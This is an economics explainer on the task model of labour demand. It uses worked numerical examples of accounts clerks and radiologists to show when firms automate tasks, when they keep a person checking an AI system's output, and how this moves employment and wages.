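# Automation versus augmentation: the task model of labour demand and the thresholds at which firms switch

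## Tasks, jobs and two ways to use a machine

The task model is the main framework in economics for studying what new machines do to work. Economists who use it describe production as a set of tasks and ask which tasks firms give to people and which to machines. A task is a unit of work that a firm can assign to a person, a machine or both. A job is the bundle of tasks that a firm assigns to one worker. Most machines can do only some of the tasks in a job, and the worker's prospects then depend a good deal on the tasks that remain.

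Firms can use a machine in two ways. In automation, the machine does the task and no person checks it. In augmentation, a person still does or checks the task with the machine's help. The two can move the demand for workers in opposite directions, so economists want to know when a firm will choose one over the other.

### One job in six tasks

Accounts clerks keep a firm's financial records. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a page in the US government's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for them. These include recording transactions, matching orders with invoices, reconciling bank records, preparing the payroll, reporting discrepancies, and answering questions about particular accounts.

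Whether a machine can replace an accounts clerk is a hard question to answer as it stands, because these tasks call for different things. Posting a receipt to the right column follows a rule. Sorting out a discrepancy may mean ringing a supplier and judging whether the invoice or the delivery note is wrong. Suppose, then, that a firm buys an AI system that reads documents and makes entries in the ledger. It might arrange the work like this:

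| Task | What the machine does | What the clerk does | Use of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording transactions | Reads each receipt and posts the entry | Nothing | Automation |
| Matching orders with invoices | Pairs the documents and files them | Nothing | Automation |
| Reconciling bank records | Proposes a match for each line | Approves or corrects each match | Augmentation |
| Preparing the payroll | Calculates pay and deductions | Checks the figures before paying | Augmentation |
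| Reporting discrepancies | Flags odd entries | Finds the cause and reports it | Augmentation |
| Answering questions about accounts | Nothing | Answers them | None |

The firm has bought one system for one worker and uses it for both automation and augmentation. If the manager decides that the clerk no longer needs to approve the bank matches, reconciliation goes from augmentation to automation, even though the software has not changed.

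### Why "AI can do this task" does not settle hiring

Labour demand is how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. For example, a bookkeeping firm with 40 clients, each needing ten hours of clerks' time a week, buys 400 hours, or ten full-time clerks. If it automates recording and matching, which saves three hours per client, it needs only 280 hours for the same 40 clients, and three clerks lose their jobs. But each client also costs less to serve. If the firm cuts its fee and ends up with 58 clients, it needs 406 hours, slightly more than before.

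The arithmetic is the same if the machine only assists. If clerks still check everything but take seven hours per client instead of ten, the firm has the same surplus of clerks until it gains new clients. Augmentation therefore doesn't guarantee employment. Each new client adds some hours for clerks as long as they do or check part of the work, so the difference appears when machines do all of it and new clients add none.

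Radiology is the best-known case of a forecast that skipped these steps. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than doctors. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, counts over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and notes that several companies' products beat radiologists on benchmark tests. Yet in 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. In November 2026 O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, still found radiologists in demand and health systems short of imaging staff, though both work on training schemes for such staff and so have an interest in that conclusion.

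Mousa gives three reasons. First, a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Second, law and insurance favour augmentation. The FDA sets much stricter requirements for tools that work alone than for tools that leave a physician to read the scan and sign, and many malpractice policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. Third, reading images is a minority of the job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors.

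That last figure does not apply to a radiologist who reads scans from home all day. The technology is also advancing. Most of the models Mousa surveyed look for a single finding, whereas Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that draft preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses.

Demand for scans matters too. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT. Mousa reports that no radiologist lost a job in the switch, and that imaging use per 1,000 insured patients in America rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images were not the only cause. Radiology is also an unusually protected occupation. Mousa's own counterexample is content moderation, where machines make 94 per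 cent of the decisions at Facebook.

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages, and a firm can stop at any of them. A capable system may still cost more than the employee once the firm counts development, running costs and the damage its errors would do.

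Exposure can mislead even where firms go through all the stages. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American office jobs that both lost many routine tasks to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

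Autor and Thompson attribute the split to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost the simpler bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that required some knowledge and kept counting, stocking and weighing, so more people could do the job and the pay fell. The same pattern holds on average across the 303 occupations in their data.

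If they are right, the number of accounting clerks fell partly because the supply of qualified people shrank, and headcount alone cannot show whether demand for their labour rose or fell. They concede that clerks may instead have become so productive that customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Firms can also keep hiring while headcount falls. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of these clerks will fall by 6 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but still expects about 144,100 openings a year as firms replace people who leave.

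Whether a firm automates a task also depends on whether it can separate that task from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the observation that labour markets set prices for whole jobs rather than for the tasks within them. Where a firm can separate the tasks cheaply, AI takes over some of them and the job narrows, which hurts workers if customers buy little more when the price falls. Where the tasks are hard to separate, AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker stays. For example, an accounts clerk who no longer posts the entries may be slower to see why one of them is wrong, and a firm that notices this has reason to keep posting and checking in the same job.

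### How economists came to study tasks

Economists who studied wages and technology in the 1990s mostly used a simpler model, in which skilled and unskilled labour went into one economy-wide production function and technology made one or the other more productive. As Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo point out in *Tasks at work* (2025), skill-biased progress in such a model always raises the real wages of low-skilled workers, even as it widens the wage gap with skilled workers. But the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell. The model did not allow for machines taking over tasks that people used to do.

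Zeira (1998), in *Workers, machines, and economic growth*, had already built a model with such machines. Firms can run each of many product lines with workers or with machines, which save labour but require capital. A firm buys a machine only if it saves more in wages than it costs. A machine that costs $60 a day and saves eight hours of work is therefore worth buying only if the wage is above $7.50 an hour. That wage is the simplest kind of switching threshold, a relative cost at which the firm's cheapest way of doing a task changes, and it does not account for how well the machine works. Zeira concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt such inventions, and that adoption then widens the productivity differences between countries. Zeira (2005) later described a feedback in which high wages give firms a reason to use machines, and industrialisation raises wages.

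Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argue that computers can take over routine tasks, meaning tasks a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. A bookkeeper's calculations are routine, but resolving discrepancies is not. A fall in the price of computing can therefore replace the bookkeeper in the first task and make them more productive in the second. They also note that a machine need not copy the worker. Cash machines, for example, took over much of what bank tellers did without checking signatures or making conversation.

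To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations with census and survey records for 1960 to 1998. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 adopted computers faster. A routine share ten percentage points higher was associated with a rank about 19 percentiles higher in computer adoption by 1997, although the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries. Across the whole economy, work moved towards routine information-processing in the 1960s, then away from it after 1970 and towards analysis, management and dealing with people. The decline in routine information-processing was steepest where computers spread fastest. These findings are correlations, because they could not compare two identical economies of which only one got cheap computers. They relied instead on the timing of the changes and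 on ruling out other explanations, such as rising education.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" has a method that has held up better than its boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks. The paper classed deciphering the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, because nobody could write down the rules for a computer to follow. Machine-learning systems learn the rules from examples, so whether a task is routine is no longer a good guide to whether a machine can take it over.

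Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, brought workers' skills and machines into one model. Low-, middle- and high-skilled workers divide up tasks ranging from simple to complex, and each group does the tasks in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those where it is most productive relative to the others. Machines can take over some of these tasks. If they take over tasks in the middle of the range, middle-skilled workers have to move to simpler or more complex tasks and compete with the people already doing them. In this model, technology can lower some workers' real wages, which the older models ruled out for this kind of progress. Most later work on automation, including the formal model of labour demand, builds on this version.

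### Where the line runs

Writers who distinguish automation from augmentation draw the line in different places. Acemoglu and colleagues define automation as equipment, software or algorithms taking over tasks that people performed. A better drill doesn't count, because the worker still does the drilling, only faster. They also object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", because a technology that helps workers with some of their tasks can still lower their wages if demand for those tasks rises little when their price falls.

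In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) instead classify a task by whether a person verifies the AI's output. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, the firm has automated the fetching and the analysis and augmented the drafting. Researchers who work with chat records, as in *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), cannot observe the firm and classify use by how the user talks to the AI. Telling it to produce the whole thing counts as automation, and going back and forth with it counts as augmentation.

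These tests can give three different answers for the same piece of work. Suppose the accounts clerk gives a chatbot a one-line instruction to write a reminder to a customer who has not paid, then reads the letter and sends it. This is automation if judged by the conversation, but augmentation if judged by the checking. If judged by who has the task, the answer depends on how finely the work is divided, since the machine now does the writing but the clerk still approves the letter. A percentage of "automated" work from a chat log may therefore not measure the same thing as one from a firm's records.

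Here, a task is augmented if a person still does part of it or checks it, and automated if the machine works alone. Partial automation, where a machine does part of a task and people do the rest, therefore counts as augmentation, which is how most authors treat it. This test is useful because it reflects what the firm saves and pays. A firm that lets the machine work alone saves a clerk's time but pays for the mistakes the clerk would have caught.

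## Theory: how the task model gets from a machine to labour demand

A machine that takes over a task reduces the hours of labour needed for each unit a firm sells, but it can also increase sales. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) provides the standard model of the net effect on labour demand. The model first determines which tasks firms give to machines, and then how that changes the demand for labour.

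### Which tasks go to the machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a line of tasks that all go into the final product. They order the tasks by labour's comparative advantage, so that γ(i), the number of machine-hours needed to match one hour of a worker's time in task i, rises along the line. In a bookkeeping firm, posting receipts would come early and settling a dispute with a supplier would come late.

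Machines stop at one of two points. The technical limit, I, is the last task that any existing machine can do. The cost limit, Ĩ, is the last task that a machine does more cheaply than a person. If a machine costs R an hour and a worker costs W, then an hour's worth of task i costs R × γ(i) by machine and W by hand. The two costs are equal where

γ(Ĩ) = W / R

or in words, where labour's relative productivity equals the wage relative to the machine's price. A firm that minimises its costs uses machines up to whichever limit comes first, so the actual boundary is I* = min(I, Ĩ).

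Suppose a unit of output needs ten tasks, each of which takes a worker one hour. The wage W is $30 an hour and the machine's rental rate R is $12 an hour, so W/R is 2.5.

| Tasks | Machine-hours to match one worker-hour (γ) | Cost by machine | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | $12 | $30 |
| 4 to 6 | 2.25 | $27 | $30 |
| 7 to 10 | 4 | $48 | $30 |

The machine is cheaper in tasks 1 to 6. If engineers have so far made it work only on tasks 1 to 3, the technical limit binds. The firm automates those three tasks and would automate three more if it could. A rise in wages does not change which tasks it automates, because the machine cannot yet do task 4. Suppose an invention then lets the machine do all ten tasks. The boundary moves to task 6 and stops there, because the cost limit now binds. The firm would not use further inventions of the same kind, and it would automate tasks 7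 to 10 only if the wage passed $48 or the machine's rent fell to, say, $7.

Research moves the technical limit, while wages, interest rates, taxes and equipment prices move the cost limit. Zeira's wage threshold is the cost limit for a single task. The task model assumes that a machine either can or cannot do a task, and that nobody has to check its work for errors. Explaining how firms make choices about checking therefore requires a different model.

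### How much sales have to grow

When the machine does tasks 1 to 3, the cost of a unit falls from $300 to $246, made up of $210 in wages and $36 in machine rent, and the work needed falls from ten hours to seven. This drop in hours is the displacement effect, the fall in labour demand when a machine takes over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises labour demand, because lower costs let the firm sell more and each extra unit needs seven hours of work.

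The size of the productivity effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by one per cent. Assume that the wage stays at $30 and that the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. To keep all its workers busy it has to sell 10/7, or 1.43, times as many units. If the elasticity is a constant e, a price cut from $300 to $246 multiplies sales by (300/246)^e. The firm therefore breaks even on hours when

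e = ln(10/7) / ln(300/246) ≈ 1.8

The table does the same sum for other machines, starting from a firm that sells 100 units and buys 1,000 hours of work.

| Technology | Cost per unit | Hours per unit | Total hours if e = 0.5 | Total hours if e = 1 | Total hours if e = 2 | Break-even e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takes 3 tasks at $12 each | $246 | 7 | 773 | 854 | 1,041 | 1.8 |
| Machine takes 3 tasks at $27 each | $291 | 7 | 711 | 722 | 744 | 11.7 |
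| Machine takes 9 tasks at $12 each | $138 | 1 | 147 | 217 | 473 | 3.0 |
| Free tool makes workers faster | $210 | 7 | 837 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 1.0 |

The break-even elasticity in the last column is about 1/(1 − m) when a machine takes a small share of the tasks and costs a fraction m of what the worker cost. This approximation gives 1.7 for the $12 machine and 10 for the $27 machine, slightly below the exact figures because three tasks in ten is not a small share.

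The free tool does best for hours, but it still reduces them if the elasticity is below 1. Its advantage comes entirely from being free, since a machine that took over three tasks outright at no cost would have the same break-even elasticity of 1. For this firm, the effect on hours depends on how much it pays for the hours it saves, and "automation" or "augmentation" is only a rough guide to that. The distinction is sharpest when a machine takes all ten tasks, because then no elasticity is high enough to keep hours from falling.

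In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the much-repeated remark that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the other 10 per cent. The economist Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to do, and firms might need fewer of them. In the example, a firm that automates nine tasks in ten has to sell ten times as much to keep everyone employed. At $12 a task, that requires a demand elasticity of 3.

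Both assumptions in the example overstate the productivity effect. If the firm passes on only half of the saving, the price falls by 9 per cent instead of 18, and the break-even for the first machine rises from 1.8 to 3.8. It also rises to 3.8 if, instead, wages are only half of the product's cost and the rest is materials or rent. This second change also raises the free tool's break-even from 1 to about 2.2.

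Automation can also help labour by improving the work that people still do. Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and gives more attention to a difficult negotiation. If that work gets better, customers may buy more even at the old price, so the firm needs a smaller sales response to the price cut.

### What changes when wages can move

One firm can take the wage as given, but an economy as a whole cannot. If firms together want less labour and the number of workers stays the same, the wage falls. Economists therefore follow the total wage bill, which equals the value of output times labour's share of it:

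W × L = Y × s

Displacement lowers labour's share s, and productivity raises output Y. In the simplest version of the model, firms spend the same amount on every task, so s is the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 per cent of the tasks and machines take over one more percentage point, labour's share falls to 59 per cent, which would cut the wage bill by about 1.7 per cent if output stayed the same. Output rises by about 1 per cent times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's cost in those tasks. The wage bill therefore grows only if the worker costs more than 5.3 times as much as the machine. This threshold is higher when machines already do more of the tasks, and it would be 2.7 in an economy where people still did everything.

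That calculation holds the stock of machines fixed. In the long run firms build more machines until the return on them falls back to its original level. If the model has only one kind of worker, wages then end up higher than before, because labour is the only input still scarce and so receives the savings. Labour's share of income is still lower. Automation can therefore cut wages for a time before raising them, but the model does not predict how long that time will be. With several kinds of worker, those who lost their tasks may not be the ones who gain.

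A labour economics lecture at MIT (2026) describes automation in task models as "first-order bad, second-order okay". Automation directly reduces labour demand by taking tasks from workers, and the gains come afterwards through productivity.

### So-so automation

In the table, the $27 machine is the worst of the four for labour demand at any elasticity, relative to the hours it removes. The firm still buys it because it saves $3 a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call such technologies "so-so", meaning good enough for firms to adopt but not to make the product much cheaper. They displace as many people as a highly productive machine would but create almost none of the extra demand. Self-service checkouts are the usual example, since the shop needs fewer cashiers but groceries cost about the same.

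For a given set of tasks, workers are therefore better off with a better machine. This doesn't necessarily mean that very capable AI is good for workers, because a more capable machine usually also does more tasks, and the first effect of that is displacement.

So-so machines appear wherever the firm is near its cost limit, since the saving at the limit is zero. They also appear where the wage is higher than what the worker could earn elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. Suppose the worker on $30 could get only $24 in another job. The firm gains by using the $27 machine, but the economy spends $27 to free up labour worth $24. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents. They add that managers can gain from a machine that makes the firm less productive overall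 if it shifts enough income from workers to shareholders.

Machines can also get better at tasks they already do. If the rent on the first machine falls from $12 to $6 an hour, the unit cost drops from $246 to $228 and the hours per unit stay at seven. No worker loses a task, sales grow, and with an elasticity of 1 the firm's hours rise from 854 to 921. Labour gains only because the technical limit stops the firm at task 3. If the machine could do all ten tasks, at $6 an hour it would be cheaper than a worker in all of them, since even tasks 7 to 10 would cost only $24 each, and the firm would need no labour. Whether cheaper computing helps workers therefore depends on whether automation is limited by what machines can do or by what they cost.

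### New tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that labour's share of income in the United States rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century. If machines only took tasks away, it should have been falling since the first spinning machines. It did fall steeply in American manufacturing, from 74 per cent of value added in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. But labour's share is higher in rich countries, which automate more, than in poor ones. In 2020 it was about 60 per cent of GDP in North America and 43 per cent in northern Africa.

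Cheap yarn from the spinning mills raised the demand for weavers for a while, and then power looms took over the weaving. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. Productivity alone is unlikely to explain this reversal.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer is new tasks, which did not exist before and in which people have the advantage. In the model, each new task joins the far end of the line and replaces the oldest task at the near end, which a machine was doing. Economists call the resulting rise in labour demand reinstatement. In the example, the firm might drop one of its three automated tasks, a standard monthly report, and have a person write advice for each client instead. The unit now costs $264 and takes eight hours. If clients think the result is worth 10 per cent more, they pay $240 for what used to cost $246. Each unit of value now takes 7.3 hours (eight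 divided by 1.1) instead of seven, so the firm buys more labour even if its clients want no more value than before.

This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that new tasks always raise labour demand, while automation can raise or lower it. To see which force was stronger in practice, they looked for changes in each American industry's labour share that were not explained by changes in wages and machine prices, and counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. By this measure, employment growth slowed in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly. When an industry automates and invents new tasks at the same time, the method captures only the net effect, so it probably understates both displacement and reinstatement.

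There is some reason to expect the two forces to balance. In the 2018 model, automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, so inventors gain less from automating more tasks and more from creating new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the economy can settle into steady growth in which automation and the creation of new tasks both continue. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, every task ends up automated.

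New tasks appear in large numbers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. The job title "data scientist", for example, dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new work pays a premium because the expertise it needs is scarce, and traces the appearance of new work to rises in demand in particular places and periods. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes one such case, the building of American war plants during the Second World War, which seems to have helped local workers into better-paid and more skilled jobs.

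New work can fail to make up for lost tasks in two ways. First, new jobs do not always require new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, and they paid little because almost anyone could learn them quickly. Second, new work may go to different people. Between 1940 and 1980, it appeared across much the same range of occupations as existing work, including skilled factory and clerical jobs. After 1980, automation hit production and office workers hardest, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, which the people who had lost their tasks often could not get.

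### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The model so far has assumed that all workers are identical and that every task takes an hour. Autor and Thompson, whose comparison of accounting and inventory clerks showed pay and headcount moving in opposite directions, change both assumptions. In their model each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Tasks are ranked by the expertise they require, and a worker can do every task at or below their own level but none above it.

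Automating the hardest task in a job lets less skilled people do it, as with the inventory clerks, and so acts like an increase in the supply of workers, while automating the easiest task, as with the accounting clerks, acts like a decrease in supply. A change in the number of tasks acts more like a change in demand. Occupations that gained tasks between 1977 and 2018 grew and paid more, and those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay did not fall.

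Testing this requires a measure of how much expertise a task requires. Autor and Thompson built one from the words in official job descriptions, assuming that a rare word found mainly in one field, such as engineering or plumbing, indicates specialised knowledge. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Their measure predicts wage levels across occupations, which is some evidence that it captures what employers pay for.

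The model assumes a price elasticity above 1. This rules out, by assumption, the other explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The rise in clerks' pay is some evidence against that explanation, since weaker demand alone should have lowered pay. The evidence is inconclusive because average pay also rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave first.

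AI can also make a hard task easier for a person to do without taking the task away. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and model it separately from automation and augmentation. In their model, augmentation raises a person's productivity in a task, automation adds the task to the set that capital can do, and simplification lowers the skill the task requires. They estimated how skills affect pay from a long-running survey of Americans, had language models rate what AI could do to each task, and simulated slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

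In the moderate case, Althoff and Reichardt project that average wages rise by 28 per cent and that the ratio of high earners' wages (the 90th percentile) to low earners' (the 10th) falls by 24 per cent. Nearly all of this fall comes from simplification. The occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as Autor and Thompson's account would suggest. Allowing for the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, shrinks the projected wage gain to 0.3 per cent, though inequality still falls by 15 per cent.

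Averages for an occupation can also hide opposite effects on the people in it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, let workers differ in skill at each task in the bundle. When a machine takes over document processing, a lawyer who excelled at it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains, because both now spend their time on clients. In their simulation of language models, people who chose office work because they were good at handling information leave those jobs and take large pay cuts. Those who are better at coordination or customer service stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who switch into these jobs after automation removes the tasks that had kept them out. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate this effect, so their results exclude the sales response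 that drives the table above.

### The dispute over "pro-worker" AI

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that governments should encourage uses of AI that help workers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", and they sort technologies into five types. Tools that make workers faster and tools that make machines better may or may not be pro-worker, because higher output can lower prices. The same is true of tools that let less expert workers do an expert's task, since newcomers gain but the experts already doing the task may lose. Automation is not pro-worker, and only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously so.

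They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but may also let novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. They think firms and developers invest too little in the second and third kinds, partly because of rents and partly because AI companies aim to build machines that can do everything people can.

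Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that the effect on labour is a property of the economy and not of the technology. Fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks and makes each farmer more productive. But people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of the bank teller's job but helped employment by leading banks to open more branches. The iPhone reduced the number of tellers by making mobile banking possible and branches less useful.

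The fertiliser case is sound, and the free tool in the table has the same effect, cutting hours from 1,000 to 837 at an elasticity of 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues do not deny this, and they classify labour-augmenting tools as ambiguous. The iPhone is a weaker example because mobile banking moved deposits and transfers from tellers to software and customers, which is displacement in the task model. Nobody designed the iPhone to replace bank tellers, so the case does show that displacement can come from a product that nobody would have thought to classify as automation.

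Tadepalli's conclusion still goes further than the argument supports. Demand determines whether the firm ends up with more hours or fewer, but the technology and its price determine how responsive demand must be for hours to rise. That threshold is 1 for the free tool, 1.8 for the $12 machine and 11.7 for the $27 machine, whoever the customers are. In any economy where the three are alternatives, workers do best with the free tool and worst with the $27 machine. At the extremes, demand hardly matters for the task concerned. If a machine does the whole task, extra sales bring back no hours in it, and a new task that only people can do adds hours however customers respond.

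Tadepalli is right that even an ideal tool shifts spending between industries, and that some workers will lose from the shift. This objection is strong for technologies that create new tasks, because Acemoglu and colleagues describe them as making only winners. The task model's result is about total labour demand, and some workers can lose even when the total rises. Cars, for example, created the work of the motor mechanic but ended most work with horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves found that, when workers differ in skill, inequality rises during periods of faster task creation as well as faster automation.

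Another problem is that nobody can tell from the tool alone which type it belongs to. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively count More Like This, a search tool that finds earlier patents for American patent examiners, as pro-worker, but add that it may merely save labour if it only speeds up examiners' existing tasks. They also compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss its delivery drivers, and suspect that the two are much the same technology with different intentions behind them. A public body that gave grants for pro-worker AI would have to predict how employers will use each tool, which Tadepalli doubts anyone can do.

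He is more sympathetic to proposals that change firms' incentives, such as equal tax treatment for wages and software, but regards them as redistribution under another name. The task model gives a reason to disagree. Suppose a machine costs $32 a task, the worker costs $30, and a tax break on software refunds $5. The firm pays $27 and automates. Each task now uses $2 more in resources, and labour hours per unit of output fall as much as they would with a far better machine. Ending the tax break returns the cost limit to $30 and leaves the task with the worker, so the policy changes which machines firms use as well as who gets the money.

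## Theory: when a firm checks the machine and when it lets it work alone

Most AI systems do a task well only some of the time, and the task model does not account for this. A firm that buys one can have a clerk do the task by hand, have the machine do it while a clerk checks, or let the machine do it alone. The cheapest choice depends on how often the machine succeeds, what a check costs, and how much damage an unnoticed error does.

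### Two thresholds for one task

Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour takes an hour to reconcile a client's bank statement. The calculation below uses invented figures and does not come from a published study. It needs four quantities:

- M is the cost of doing the task by hand, here $30.
- c is the checking cost, here $6, or 12 minutes of the clerk's time.
- L is the loss from an error that nobody notices, here $330.
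- q is the machine's success rate, the share of statements it reconciles correctly.

Assume that running the machine costs nothing, checks catch every error, and the clerk redoes each failed statement by hand without mistakes. The average cost of a statement is then M by hand, c + (1 − q)M with checks, and (1 − q)L if the machine works alone.

Checked use beats hand work when c + (1 − q)M is less than M, which simplifies to

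q > c / M

This is the adoption threshold. Letting the machine work alone beats checking it when (1 − q)L is less than c + (1 − q)M, or

q > 1 − c / (L − M)

This is the automation threshold. With the figures above, the firm adopts the machine at a success rate of 0.20 and stops checking it at 0.98.

| Success rate q | By hand | Machine with checks | Machine alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
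| 0.10 | $30 | $33.00 | $297.00 | By hand |
| 0.50 | $30 | $21.00 | $165.00 | Checks |
| 0.90 | $30 | $9.00 | $33.00 | Checks |
| 0.95 | $30 | $7.50 | $16.50 | Checks |
| 0.98 | $30 | $6.60 | $6.60 | Tie |
| 0.99 | $30 | $6.30 | $3.30 | Alone |

A machine that fails four times in five is just about worth using, because a check costs much less than the task. The automation threshold is high because an error that goes uncaught costs the firm $330. Catching the error avoids that loss but means redoing the task for $30, so it saves $300. When 2 per cent of statements contain an error, a check saves $6 on average, which is exactly what it costs.

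The firm skips the checking stage if checks cost more than M(L − M)/L, or about $27 here, because the adoption threshold is then higher than the automation threshold. It moves straight from hand work to automation once q passes 1 − M/L, or 0.91. This happens when checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it, for example when the only way to check a reconciliation is to do it again.

Banerjee and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where people and machines are the only options for each task and their costs are adjusted for risk. The firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper and switches abruptly when the other becomes cheaper. In this model, people and machines share a task only if their costs are equal or a rule, such as a minimum human share, requires it. When checking the machine's work is cheap, the firm has a reason to use both without such a rule.

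### What moves the thresholds

| Change | M | c | L | Adoption threshold | Automation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $6 | $330 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Wage doubles | $60 | $12 | $330 | 0.20 | 0.956 |
| Checks take half as long | $30 | $3 | $330 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Errors cost ten times as much | $30 | $6 | $3,300 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| Errors cost little | $30 | $6 | $90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

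A higher wage leads firms to automate sooner, as in the task model, but only because the table fixes the loss from an error at $330. If that loss consists of eleven hours of staff time spent fixing the error, doubling the wage also doubles the loss, and the automation threshold stays at 0.98. Higher wages therefore speed up unsupervised use mainly where errors cause losses other than staff time, such as fines or lost clients.

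Faster checking delays the point at which a firm lets the machine work alone. If a tool highlights doubtful entries and cuts the clerk's checking time from twelve minutes to six, the machine becomes worth adopting sooner and worth supervising for longer. Employers often buy such tools to save labour, and the tools do reduce the time spent on each statement, but they also give the firm a reason to keep the clerk.

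The price of running the machine affects only the adoption threshold. If each statement costs $3 to process, that threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The automation threshold doesn't change, because the firm pays the $3 whether or not a clerk checks the result.

While the firm checks the machine's work, each statement takes 12 minutes to check plus the time to redo failures. At a success rate just under 0.98, the average is about 13 minutes, down from an hour. Because the machine is free, the break-even elasticity is 1, as for the free tool in the earlier example. Past the threshold, the firm stops checking and the statements no longer take any labour.

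When the firm stops checking the machine's work, it saves almost nothing at first, because the two ways of working cost the same at the threshold. This last step to automation is therefore so-so automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, even if the machine is excellent. The exception is when staff correct the errors. If each error takes eleven hours to repair and 2 per cent of statements contain one, repairs take about 13 minutes per statement, as long as checking did. The work then moves from checking to repairing and shrinks as the machine improves.

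### How firms find out whether they have crossed

Published models give similar rules. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out one for software that reads figures from financial documents. A review is worth its cost when

q < 1 − r − c/L

where r is the share of figures that are still wrong after a person has reviewed them. There is no M because the rule leaves out the cost of redoing the work. With the figures above and a perfect reviewer the cut-off is 0.982, and with a reviewer who leaves 1 per cent of figures wrong it is 0.972. The worse people are at checking, the sooner a firm does better without them.

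In Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the worker decides how long to check, and a longer check is more likely to find any error. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above a threshold, which is the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time lost when an error is missed rather than repaired. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is 0.85 per cent.

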